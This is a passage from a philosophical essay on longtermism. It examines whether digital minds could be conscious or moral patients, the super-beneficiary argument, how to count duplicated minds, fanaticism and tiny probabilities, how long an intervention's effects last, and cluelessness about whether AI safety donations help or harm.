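Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument and accepts that nobody can disprove the alternatives. The philosopher Ned Block thinks it begs the question. If consciousness depends on biological material, the chips would change the man's experience, and people often fail to notice changes in their experience. Chalmers can answer that people usually miss such changes because they are distracted, whereas the man at the game would still be wrong about his experience however carefully he attended to it.

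Other critics doubt that anyone could make the chips, and Seth (2025) collects several of their reasons in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons and passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals, which makes their signalling hard to separate from their metabolism. If a silicon brain would inevitably work a little differently, Chalmers's argument no longer shows that its experience would be the same. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only brain cells can have the right organization, in which case no computer would be conscious.

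Chalmers's argument applies most directly to brain emulations. A language model does not share the fine-grained organization of anyone's brain, so the claim that it is conscious would need separate support.

Seth thinks that consciousness depends on our being living organisms. One of his arguments is that brains may be too energy-efficient to work like ordinary computers, which use energy on constant error correction so that software gives the same result on any suitable machine. If so, whatever computing brains do may be inseparable from living tissue. Seth grants that his objections do not show that silicon can't be conscious. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on AI's current path and more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living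 systems.

The philosopher Bradford Saad is more optimistic and puts the probability that AI systems could be moral patients at about 70%. In *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, he observes that people reliably have the same kinds of experience in the same circumstances, even though cell activity and neurotransmitter levels vary a great deal. If experience depended on fine biological detail, he would expect it to vary much more. He also thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if consciousness needed one specific biological feature and evolution happened to produce it. This second argument seems weaker, because a species without that feature would have no one conscious to notice its absence.

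This dispute may matter less for the far future than for today's AI. Engineers with a million years to work could perhaps build hardware with whatever lifelike properties consciousness needs. But a machine that had to keep itself alive might be harder than ordinary software to copy, speed up or send to another star. That could lower the largest population estimates, which assume that digital minds can live almost anywhere.

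#### Moral status without consciousness

Philosophers who think a being can have interests without being conscious may base moral status on agency, such as the ability to reflect on one's goals and act for reasons, or on having desires. Shulman and Bostrom note that if a preference is just whatever best explains a system's goal-directed behaviour, then computers can clearly have preferences, whether or not they can feel. These theories need some further requirement, such as psychological complexity, to exclude things like thermostats, which also act as if they wanted the room at a certain temperature.

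Saad gives this route some weight but isn't convinced by it. Philosophers developed theories of welfare with conscious beings in mind, and may have taken consciousness for granted. It is easier to believe that friendship benefits a conscious person than that it benefits a being that acts like a friend but feels nothing.

Saad thinks another argument would be strong if experiences are just brain states or functional states. Some states would then differ only slightly from a pleasant experience but fall just short of being experiences. If a tiny difference in a state cannot make a large moral difference, those states matter almost as much as the pleasure does, and a computer might have them. Saad favours a different view of experience, so this raises his confidence only a little. Many tiny differences can also add up to a large one, so the argument applies only to states fairly close to being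 experiences.

#### What experts expect

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad put these questions to 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 academics, including philosophers and cognitive scientists, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines digital minds narrowly, as computer systems with subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

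| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Digital minds will exist at some point | 73% |
| They will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| They will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| They will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| They will exist by 2100 | 65% |
| A computer could have welfare without experience | 10% |

Caviola and Saad also asked how fast the population of digital minds would grow if the first one were a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median answers were five years to reach the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans and ten years to reach that of a trillion. A minority expected far slower growth, which raised the mean for a trillion to about 500 years, excluding those who answered "never".

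These numbers come from people who were unusually likely to take the subject seriously, since most reported some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or the LessWrong forum, where digital minds are a familiar topic. The digital minds researchers gave a median of about 50% for 2040, while the forecasters, of whom there were only seven, gave 15%. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola said his own estimates are perhaps slightly lower than the survey's. On the other hand, a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, which Caviola and Saad use for comparison, gave medians of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100 for AI with subjective experience.

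There is also no agreed test for consciousness in a computer, so nobody will be able to score these forecasts for accuracy. The survey is good evidence that many people who have thought about digital minds consider them likely, but much weaker evidence about which systems would be conscious.

### Minds that get more out of every resource

Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. Shulman and Bostrom think technology could produce something similar, a *super-beneficiary*, which is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. This differs from having a higher moral status than humans, which would make a being's interests count for more than equal human interests. Their argument requires only that digital minds could have at least the same moral status as people.

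Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways for a digital mind to become a super-beneficiary. Two of them hardly depend on any theory of welfare. Software is easy to copy, so given enough hardware, a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human one does in centuries. Each mind might also need little energy. In one of their examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

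Digital minds could also run faster. Computer chips cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than brains. At first, doubling the speed would take about twice the hardware, so speed does little to increase total welfare per unit of hardware. But it might let a rich digital mind buy a thousand extra years of subjective life before the century ends, which no human can do. This matters for person-affecting views because the extra years go to a mind that already exists.

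If welfare consists of pleasure, designers of digital minds could remove limits that evolution placed on it. Boredom and tolerance wear down most human enjoyments, and the pleasure of eating depends on hunger. Evolution also had reason to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal adds nearly as much to them. Designers could perhaps give a digital mind pleasures as strong as those pains, or much stronger ones.

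If welfare consists of getting what one wants, designers could create minds that want very little, such as a mind whose strongest wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. Many philosophers would deny that satisfying such a wish makes a life go well, but Shulman and Bostrom think that virtual reality could also satisfy ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and achievement with very few resources. Minds with extremely strong desires are a harder case, because the usual mathematics of preference compares one agent's desires only with each other. Multiplying them all by a thousand changes none of the agent's choices, so we need some additional way to compare minds before we can say that one wants something a thousand times more than another does.

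Other philosophers hold that knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people even if they don't enjoy or want them. A digital mind could have far more of each than a human does. The last of the nine ways concerns the size of minds. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, a fixed amount of resources produces the most welfare when divided among vast numbers of tiny minds, but if welfare grows faster, a few giant minds are best. Human-sized minds are best only if something special happens near our own scale, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a suspicious coincidence.

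Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes make their conclusion more robust, since people with different theories of welfare can each accept at least one. But the routes are not independent, because all of them fail if digital systems cannot be moral patients. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the experts' median estimate was that individual digital minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind, and the most common answer was zero. Some doubted that welfare grows in proportion to computing power, or that anyone can meaningfully compare it across such different minds. Scepticism about such large capacities does not apply to the routes that rely on low running costs. A mind with an ordinary human capacity for happiness is still a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense if it costs a hundredth as much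 to run.

#### Why rejecting utilitarianism may not help

The simplest form of utilitarianism implies that people should give everything to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful. This conflicts with most other moral theories. Under some of them, people have no duty to give away everything they own, and taking it from them would be wrong.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary political principles still cause problems if digital minds are citizens. Suppose a government pays every citizen, human or digital, the same basic income. As digital citizens multiply, the payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive, though it may still support a digital mind. If the government instead spends each dollar where it does the most good, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day for a human. If every citizen has a vote, the digital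 majority will control taxes and property.

One response is to reserve these rights for humans, but Shulman and Bostrom ask how this would differ from a doctrine of racial supremacy if digital minds have the same moral status and greater needs. People might also claim a special duty to their own community, but a digital colleague or adviser could belong to it more fully than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

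A fairer response is to apply rules that people would accept for humans with the same powers. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit reproduction or require parents to set money aside for each child. Someone who copied herself might have to share her one vote with the copies. Such rules could prevent a crisis, but they would help less if billions of needy digital minds already existed. Shulman and Bostrom have therefore shown that non-utilitarian moral theories also face a serious conflict over resources, though a less extreme one than utilitarianism, which would require handing over everything.

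Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could satisfy both sides very well. For a total utilitarian, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of all resources would be about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. The remaining 0.01% might give humans more than 90% of what they could want, because a civilization of digital minds would be so much richer than ours. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be harder to make the arrangement last once humans are a small and comparatively slow minority.

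### One program on two machines, or at ten times the speed

Suppose that running a program at normal speed for a year produces one happy year of conscious life. If an engineer runs it on two computers with identical inputs, so that both go through the same states at the same time, she has produced either one happy year or two.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states produce two experiences. He calls this view *Duplication*, and the view that there is only one experience *Unification*. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world. And in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state very probably occurs somewhere, nobody on Earth could ever cause any pain. A person's brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 one evening, when it first entered a state no other brain had been in, and stop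 two minutes later.

Bostrom also argues that measurements would be weaker evidence under Unification, the view that identical experiences count only once however many observers have them. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, a few observers will get 3.1 by mistake, but many more will get the correct reading, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. Under Unification, the correct readings would be no more frequent than the mistaken ones, and astronomers would learn much less from the measurement.

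Bostrom counts experiences and leaves open whether the two computers contain one person or two. A total utilitarian can ignore that question because she adds up welfare, but a government that gives each person one vote cannot. The dispute between Duplication and Unification has a limited effect on estimates of the future population, because digital minds that lead separate lives have different experiences and so each count even on Unification.

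#### How one mind becomes two

Bostrom also asks when the second experience begins. He imagines slicing every wire and component of a computer in half lengthwise. An imaginary line down the middle changes nothing. Once a layer of insulation separates the halves, each could respond to different inputs without affecting the other, so there are two computers and two streams of experience. Moving them apart makes no further difference. Thicker wires or a few duplicate parts therefore do not create an extra mind.

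A computer whose components sometimes respond at random could, on one lucky run, behave exactly like a perfect machine. If the components are almost perfectly reliable, the program has its usual experience, but if they are completely random, the machine only imitates the program by chance and there is no experience. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience appears suddenly at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that its *quantity* can vary by degrees. A run might produce 0.85 of an experience, which would feel the same as a whole one but add less to the total, just as one person in pain adds less than two.

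This gives critics a new reply to Chalmers. As chips replaced the man's neurons, the quantity of his experience might fall while its quality stayed the same. He would go on seeing bright red and correctly saying so until there was no experience left. Bostrom concludes only that this argument that silicon brains could be conscious is weaker than it seemed, not that Chalmers is wrong about them.

#### What speed does to the count

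If the engineer runs the program on one computer at ten times the normal speed, the happy year takes about five weeks. Shulman and Bostrom would still count it as a full year of happiness, because they would measure the time the mind experiences. If she ran it for a calendar year, she would produce one life with ten years of experience. If we measured by clock time instead, the two runs would count as about five weeks and one year.

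The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether the length of a digital mind's experience should be measured in clock time or subjective time. If clock time is the measure, slowing a painful program to a tenth of its speed would make the pain count ten times as much, even though the mind would go through the same states and describe its day in the same words. Subjective time therefore seems the better measure, at least when the program is otherwise identical.

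If we accept Duplication and measure experience in subjective time, ten separate computers and one running ten times as fast produce the same ten years of experience per calendar year, but different numbers of lives. Minds can be even harder to count in AI systems that hold many conversations at once. Caviola and Saad looked for a rule about where one digital mind ends and another begins, but could not find a suitable one. Estimating a population in numbers of lives requires such a rule, though adding up experiences often does not.

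### How a 1% chance comes to dominate the total

After all these doubts, the donor might give digital minds just a 1% chance of having moral status, which seems to make them a minor part of her calculation. The table applies her 1% to Newberry's estimates, including those for the whole reachable universe that Saad reports. It assumes that biological and digital futures are equally likely in each setting, and that an average life contains the same amount of welfare in both.

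| Setting | Biological lives | Digital lives × 1% | Digital share of expected welfare | Credence at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^16 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Solar system | 10^27 | 10^28 | 91% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^43 | 99.99999% | 1 in a billion |
| Reachable universe | 10^45 | 10^52 | 99.99999% | 1 in a billion |

None of this depends on super-beneficiaries. Saad reports that Newberry assumes digital minds in space can use only 1% of the available starlight and each need as much energy as a human brain.

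A sceptic could choose a probability below 1%, but for the two largest settings it would have to be below one in a billion. Seth's arguments do not support nearly that much confidence, and he does not claim that they do. The bias in Caviola and Saad's sample does not help her much either, because even if it had inflated the 90% median ninetyfold, the corrected figure would be 1%.

She could more easily dispute the population estimates. If digital minds never leave the solar system, and a digital future is a thousand times less likely than a biological one, biological people account for about 99% of expected welfare. If digital minds spread through the Milky Way, they have 10,000 times as much expected welfare as biological people, even at the same odds. She would have to show that large digital populations are extremely improbable, or that biological people could spread through the galaxy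 almost as well as digital minds.

Or she could dispute the assumption that the average digital life is as good as the average human life. At a 1% credence, digital minds in the Milky Way still dominate the total unless each has less than a ten-millionth of a human's welfare. Someone who thinks that human and digital welfare cannot be compared at all would reject the table, since it adds the two together, and would need another way to decide between humans and digital minds when their interests conflict.

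The sceptic might instead deny that a 1% credence in a moral claim should be weighed like a 1% chance of rain. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people disagree about how to act under moral uncertainty. Under some methods, the donor would give everything to super-beneficiaries even if she thought this was probably a mistake. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans. A rule that ignores only extremely small probabilities would not help the sceptic, because 1% is not that small.

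On a person-affecting view, a different step of the inference fails, because the donor has no reason to create happy digital minds, however many there could be.

A digital future could be good or bad, whatever the size of the digital share. Caviola and Saad asked participants to rate the total welfare of digital minds ten years after the first one is created, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5, slightly above neutral, and about 20% expected the total to be negative. Designers might make digital minds happy because happy minds work better, or they might unknowingly cause suffering in training. If a very good outcome and an equally bad one were equally likely, the expected total would be zero. Raising the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 51% would still add a fiftieth of a good life for every digital mind, or 2 × 10^41 good lives across the Milky Way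 at the donor's 1% credence. Whether anything she funds could cause such a shift depends on M4, the premise that present acts can have lasting effects.

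## Small probabilities, vast stakes and the limits of foresight

A donor can want a large and happy future population, give its interests full weight, and still distrust the calculation that links her $100 donation to that population. The calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number of lives, which is legitimate only if M5, the premise about expected value, holds even at these extremes. It also depends on her being able to tell whether her money makes the distant future better or worse.

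### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Suppose a stranger stops the donor on her way to fund bednets. He claims to have magical powers and promises to save 10^20 people in another world if she gives him the $100 instead. She puts the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10^20. Accepting his offer would then save one life in expectation, forty times as many as the bednets would. If she lowers her estimate to one in 10^30, he can promise to save 10^30 people. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a small chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly reward.

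The donor can keep her money if the probability she gives the stranger's promises falls as fast as the promises grow, and it probably should, since anyone can name a bigger number. Greaves and MacAskill consider a case that doesn't involve a suspicious stranger, in which one option saves 1,000 people for certain and the other has a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Greaves and MacAskill grant that saving the thousand seems at least permissible, and count this among the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

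*Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough value is better than any modest value that is guaranteed. M5 implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit. The total view sets no such limit, because each extra happy life adds as much value as the one before.

#### The devil's offers

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. A devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years and is 0.1% less likely to work. He will repeat the offer as often as she likes.

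| Swaps | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like an excellent trade, yet someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. If she thinks the last ticket really is better than the first, she is what Beckstead and Thomas call *reckless*, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. If she refuses one of the swaps because no number of extra years could make up for the slightly lower chance, she is *timid*. Her only other option is to say that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. This means giving up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C, and comparing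 tickets two at a time would no longer settle which one to keep.

#### What it costs to ignore small chances

The most obvious way to be timid is to ignore every outcome whose probability is below some threshold, such as one in a billion. But the results of this rule depend on how finely outcomes are divided. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and a person who listed them separately would have to ignore them all.

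Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by grouping outcomes according to how good they are. If the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome is below the threshold, that outcome can only break ties, and a matching rule covers unusually bad outcomes. The repaired rule still gives strange results near the threshold, because creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it. Very unlikely outcomes can also still decide a choice. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a good enough outcome beats any certain benefit.

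Thresholds cause another problem when people act together. Suppose $10 billion would cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a million people could each give $10,000. Each gift cuts the risk by about 1 in 100 billion. If everyone ignores chances below 1 in 1 billion, nobody gives, although they all agree that the programme is worth funding. They could apply the threshold to the programme instead of to each gift, but then they would need a rule for which gifts to count together.

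A timid person could instead hold that value has an upper limit. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring her very close to that limit, and she has to choose between two bets on a coin toss. The first bet gives her 10^10 happy years if the coin lands heads and an hour of suffering if it lands tails. The second gives her 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of suffering on tails. Since the additional happy years in the second bet are worth almost nothing to her, she should choose the first to avoid the risk of one more second of suffering.

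Limits on value also make distant events matter in odd ways. If a great many good lives exist in remote galaxies, the universe's total value may already be near its limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would improve it only trivially. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives a historical version of this objection, in which people who reject fanaticism may need to study ancient Egypt before they give to charity, because enough good lives there could reverse the ranking of their options even though they cannot affect those lives. Philosophers still dispute this argument, and it may trouble a total utilitarian more than a donor who holds a person-affecting view or cares only about her own contribution.

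#### Why some philosophers accept fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. He imagines a choice between saving one life for $2,000 and giving the money to research on running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research might have one chance in 10^100 of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. His intuition is to save the life, but he gives that intuition little weight because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance.

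Wilkinson also presents opponents of fanaticism with a dilemma. Suppose someone thinks that a one in a trillion chance of saving any number of lives is never worth more than saving 1,000 people for certain. She must then decide whether a chance that small could ever be worth more than saving one person for certain. If she says yes, multiplying the lives at stake in both options by 1,000 reverses her ranking, even though the odds and proportions stay the same. If she says no, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities where she cannot prefer a vast benefit at the lower probability to a trivial benefit at the higher one. He finds both answers more absurd than fanaticism.

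Fanaticism has problems of its own. A gamble with a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever has infinite expected value, because each term adds one unit. A fanatic who maximizes expected value must therefore think the gamble better than any amount she could win from it. Whatever she won, she would wish she could trade it for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless theory must likewise rank some gamble above each of its possible outcomes, unless the theory violates an even more plausible principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well no matter what happens.

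They also show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite payoff. If the donor follows expected value however small the probabilities are, the 10^24 people in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate stop affecting her choice as soon as some other act has a slightly better chance of producing infinitely many good lives. She might then fund positronium research or a religion instead of AI safety. An argument that needs full-blown fanaticism therefore gives little support to the causes longtermists recommend.

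#### Whether the longtermist case needs tiny chances

The donor's calculation includes two small probabilities: the chance that her money prevents a catastrophe and the chance that the future is vast.

The chance of preventing a catastrophe is not especially small for society as a whole. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion spent on AI safety would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting one. People wear helmets and seat belts to guard against much smaller risks, such as the roughly one in a million risk of death from cycling 35 miles or driving 500. But the donor's $100 has only a one in a trillion chance of making the difference, and it is hard to find an everyday precaution with odds that low. Wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive prevents roughly one death in a billion such trips, and people may have other reasons to wear one. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively trust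 their intuition about society over their intuition about individuals.

Wilkinson offers a reason to judge small gifts as part of a policy for everyone to follow. One person may never see a long shot succeed, but how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions. If they all maximize expected value, some of their long shots should succeed. This argument works best when the gambles succeed or fail independently. A million people who fund the same AI safety programme are all backing one gamble, which will probably make no difference. Still, many governments would pay to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster if the disaster were bad enough.

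Some critics think longtermism would be wrong even if we had a much better chance of improving the far future. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, grants that no available act has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, but argues that rejecting longtermism without looking at the facts would still have implausible implications. Some of these critics would have to deny that one outcome is better than another when it has more total well-being, higher average well-being and less inequality. Someone who objects only to minute probabilities does not have to deny this. She can agree that a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping a vast population would be worth taking, but doubt that anyone has such a chance.

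The other small probability is harder to avoid. The estimate of 10^24 future people depends mostly on the chance of space settlement, and it sets a very low bar for what is worth funding. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, a forum essay by someone who accepts that existential risk matters, calculates that $100 would do as much good as $100 spent on bednets if it cut existential risk by only 2.5 in 10^26. At that rate, it would be worth spending the entire annual output of the United States to lower the risk by about five in a quadrillion.

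A donor who distrusts such figures can use the restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, under which only AI safety is more cost-effective than bednets. So longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities of a vast future if they are right about the effect of spending on AI risk.

### How long an effect lasts

Even if the donor prevents a catastrophe, later events may undo what she achieved. Tarsney (2023) models this possibility in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He compares an attempt to prevent extinction in the next thousand years with a benchmark whose benefits come soon. After the thousand years, the difference a successful attempt makes lasts until some outside event wipes it out. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilization the donor saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place, so her success would make less difference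 in the end.

Suppose such events happen at a constant rate of *r* per year. The chance that the effect survives for *t* years is then e^(−rt), and on average it lasts 1/r years. If civilization stays on Earth and produces the same value *v* every year, and the intervention has a probability *p* of preventing extinction, its long-run expected value is

p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt = pv/r.

Tarsney's other model adds interstellar settlement. Ships that spread outwards in every direction at a constant speed reach a volume of space that grows with the cube of time, and so does the value of civilization. Leaving out the details of when settlement starts, and writing *k* for how much value each unit of volume adds, the formula becomes

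p × k × ∫ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6pk/r⁴.

Halving r doubles the value of the intervention in the Earthbound model but multiplies it by sixteen in the settlement model.

In the earlier pandemic example, the donor's $100 had about a 2 in 10^16 chance of preventing extinction. An Earthbound civilization has about 10^8 new lives a year, so in the Earthbound model the gift saves 2 × 10^−8 ÷ r lives, where r is the annual rate of nullifying events. To match the 0.025 lives saved by bednets, these events must happen at most once every 1.25 million years on average. If they happen once every 10,000 years, the gift saves only 0.0002 lives.

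Now suppose she adds a one in 10^18 chance that humanity fills the Milky Way and lasts as long as its stars. On Newberry's figure of 10^36 lives, this possibility alone adds 200 expected lives, a million times as many as the rest of the calculation. Most people would say they have no idea whether its probability is one in 10^18 or one in 10^25, but where she gives her money depends on which it is.

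Tarsney reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. If people simply maximize expected value, the case for longtermism looks robust. But on some plausible views about the world, longtermist interventions have higher expected value than the alternatives largely because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Longtermists then have to defend either fanaticism or empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

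In an earlier draft, *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, he sets aside ethical objections but deliberately builds his models on empirical assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper lists several of these, including cautious values for the speed of space travel and for the number and quality of future lives. Another is that r stays constant. If r fell over time, the future would be much more valuable, as it would be if extinction risk fell over time in Thorstad's model.

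Uncertainty about r also strengthens the longtermist's case, much as Chappell argued about the time of perils. If the donor is 99% sure that a nullifying event happens once a century, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it happens only once every billion years, her effect lasts about ten million years on average. Someone can act on a 1% chance without being a fanatic, though Thorstad would want evidence that such a stable future is even that likely.

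### Not knowing whether an act helps or harms

Tarsney assumes in his models that the intervention reduces the risk of extinction. For many acts, however, nobody knows whether the overall effect is good. This problem, called *cluelessness*, has a harmless form and a troubling one.

Almost everything people do has large effects they can't foresee. If the donor goes shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, she may change who is born centuries from now, and one of those people might start a war or cure a disease. But she has no more reason to expect either outcome from shopping on Tuesday than on Wednesday, so these possibilities cancel out when she compares the expected value of the two options. Hilary Greaves named this *simple cluelessness* in 2016 and argued that people can safely ignore it in everyday decisions.

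*Complex cluelessness*, also her term, arises when there are systematic reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* gives the example of Western support for Ukraine. Support might raise the risk of nuclear war with Russia, but withholding it because of nuclear threats might encourage other rulers to make such threats and so raise the risk in the long run. Each possibility has a specific argument behind it, so they do not cancel out as the effects of a shopping trip do.

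AI safety research could have the same problem. It might prevent a disaster by making AI systems more reliable, but it might also make them more profitable and so speed up the development of more dangerous ones. Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems right if the donor can't identify a specific way it could backfire, but if she can, she has to estimate how likely that is.

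#### When neither option is better

Some philosophers think that with evidence this mixed, a reasonable person should not have one exact probability. Her attitude is better described by a range. Suppose the donor's $100 changes the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, but she can't say whether it lowers or raises the risk. With 10^14 future people at stake, the gift either saves or costs 100 expected lives. If the chance that it lowers the risk is *q*, its overall expected value is

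100q − 100(1 − q) = 100(2q − 1) lives.

She thinks any value of q from 40% to 70% fits the evidence. In expectation, the gift to AI safety loses 20 lives at 40% and saves 40 at 70%. Bednets save 0.025 lives if she counts only their near-term effects. On a common rule for imprecise probabilities, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every point in the range. By this rule, AI safety is neither better nor worse than bednets.

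The two options are not equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Suppose the AI charity saves one extra life for certain, making its range −19 to 41. It is still better than bednets at some points in that range and worse at others.

Better evidence about q would help the donor decide. If the donor could rule out values below 51%, the gift would save at least two lives at every point in the range, and AI safety would clearly be the better choice. A larger future does not help, since with 10^24 people at stake the range runs from a loss of 200 billion lives to a gain of 400 billion.

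Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities includes values on which AI safety does less good than bednets, though they are less sure of this than of their claim about exact probabilities. They consider and reject a low figure of 0.001 lives per $100. That figure is still positive, so rejecting it does not answer the worry that AI safety work could do harm. To answer it, they would have to show that the reasons to expect success clearly outweigh the reasons to expect a backfire.

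Greaves and MacAskill also consider people who dislike unknown odds. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and the same attitude might favour bednets, whose near-term effects researchers have measured. They consider this attitude irrational, and add that an altruist who has it should worry about uncertainty in how the world goes, not in how much difference she makes. Extinction risk is already very uncertain, and they see no reason to think that preparing for pandemics makes it more so.

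### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The examples so far assume that the donor knows which considerations to weigh, but she may never have thought of the decisive ones. This problem is called *unawareness*. Greaves and MacAskill compare her to someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. He might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because it had never occurred to him that there could be an industrial revolution.

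They reply that people always use simplified models, and can add one more possibility to cover everything they have not thought of. Learning what that possibility contains might change the donor's mind, as any new information might, but she can still act reasonably on what she knows now. They also argue that even better options may remain undiscovered, but that this would not make the known ones any worse.

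Joe Roussos raised the problem of unawareness for longtermists in 2021, and Anthony DiGiovanni developed it at length in 2025. A central difficulty is how to value effects one has not thought of. Setting their value at zero assumes that the good and bad ones cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness, but there are reasons to expect that they don't. New technologies have often caused unforeseen harms, which suggests that the missing effects are mostly bad. But people may notice the dangers of acting more quickly than the dangers of doing nothing, in which case the missing effects could be mostly good.

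These reasons are hard to combine into a single number. Suppose the effects the donor knows about suggest that her gift saves 40 lives, but the unknown effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000 lives. The total could then be anywhere from −960 to +1,040, so her careful work on the 40 hardly matters. Undiscovered side effects therefore threaten Greaves and MacAskill's argument more than undiscovered options do, because side effects could change the value of the options she already has.

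Experience often solves this problem in ordinary life. An engineer planning a bridge can look at unexpected problems with earlier bridges and leave a suitable margin. But nobody has records of how earlier attempts to improve the next million years turned out.

### Choosing without a clear answer

The donor still has to decide what to do with her $100, and one proposal is that she settle on a best guess for q. If she thinks hard and 55% seems about right, the gift saves ten lives in expectation and she should make it. Using exact probabilities has the practical advantage that she can always compare her options. But if bednets save 0.025 lives, a best guess of 50.1% favours AI safety and a guess of 49.9% favours bednets. If her evidence gives her no reason to prefer one guess over the other, her choice is close to a whim.

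Using ranges does not rule out funding AI safety, however. If neither option is better, she may be allowed to choose either. But she can no longer claim that AI safety is the better choice, and strong longtermism is a claim about which options are best.

She could also look for goals that seem useful whatever happens, such as keeping options open, funding research or saving money for people who will know more. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and Greaves and MacAskill report that by 1990 the money had grown to nearly $5 million in Boston and $2.3 million in Philadelphia. Such a fund could pay for whatever later generations find most useful.

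DiGiovanni separates two assumptions behind such plans. The donor must expect that achieving the intermediate goal will make the future better, and that her act will help achieve it. Either expectation can be wrong. Preventing extinction keeps humanity's options open, but humanity might then create huge numbers of suffering digital minds. If the donor can't say whether humanity's survival is good overall, she has little basis for saying that a richer or better-informed humanity would be good. She might be more confident in a narrower aim, such as preventing a permanent dictatorship, but work on that could also affect the risk of extinction in ways she can't predict.

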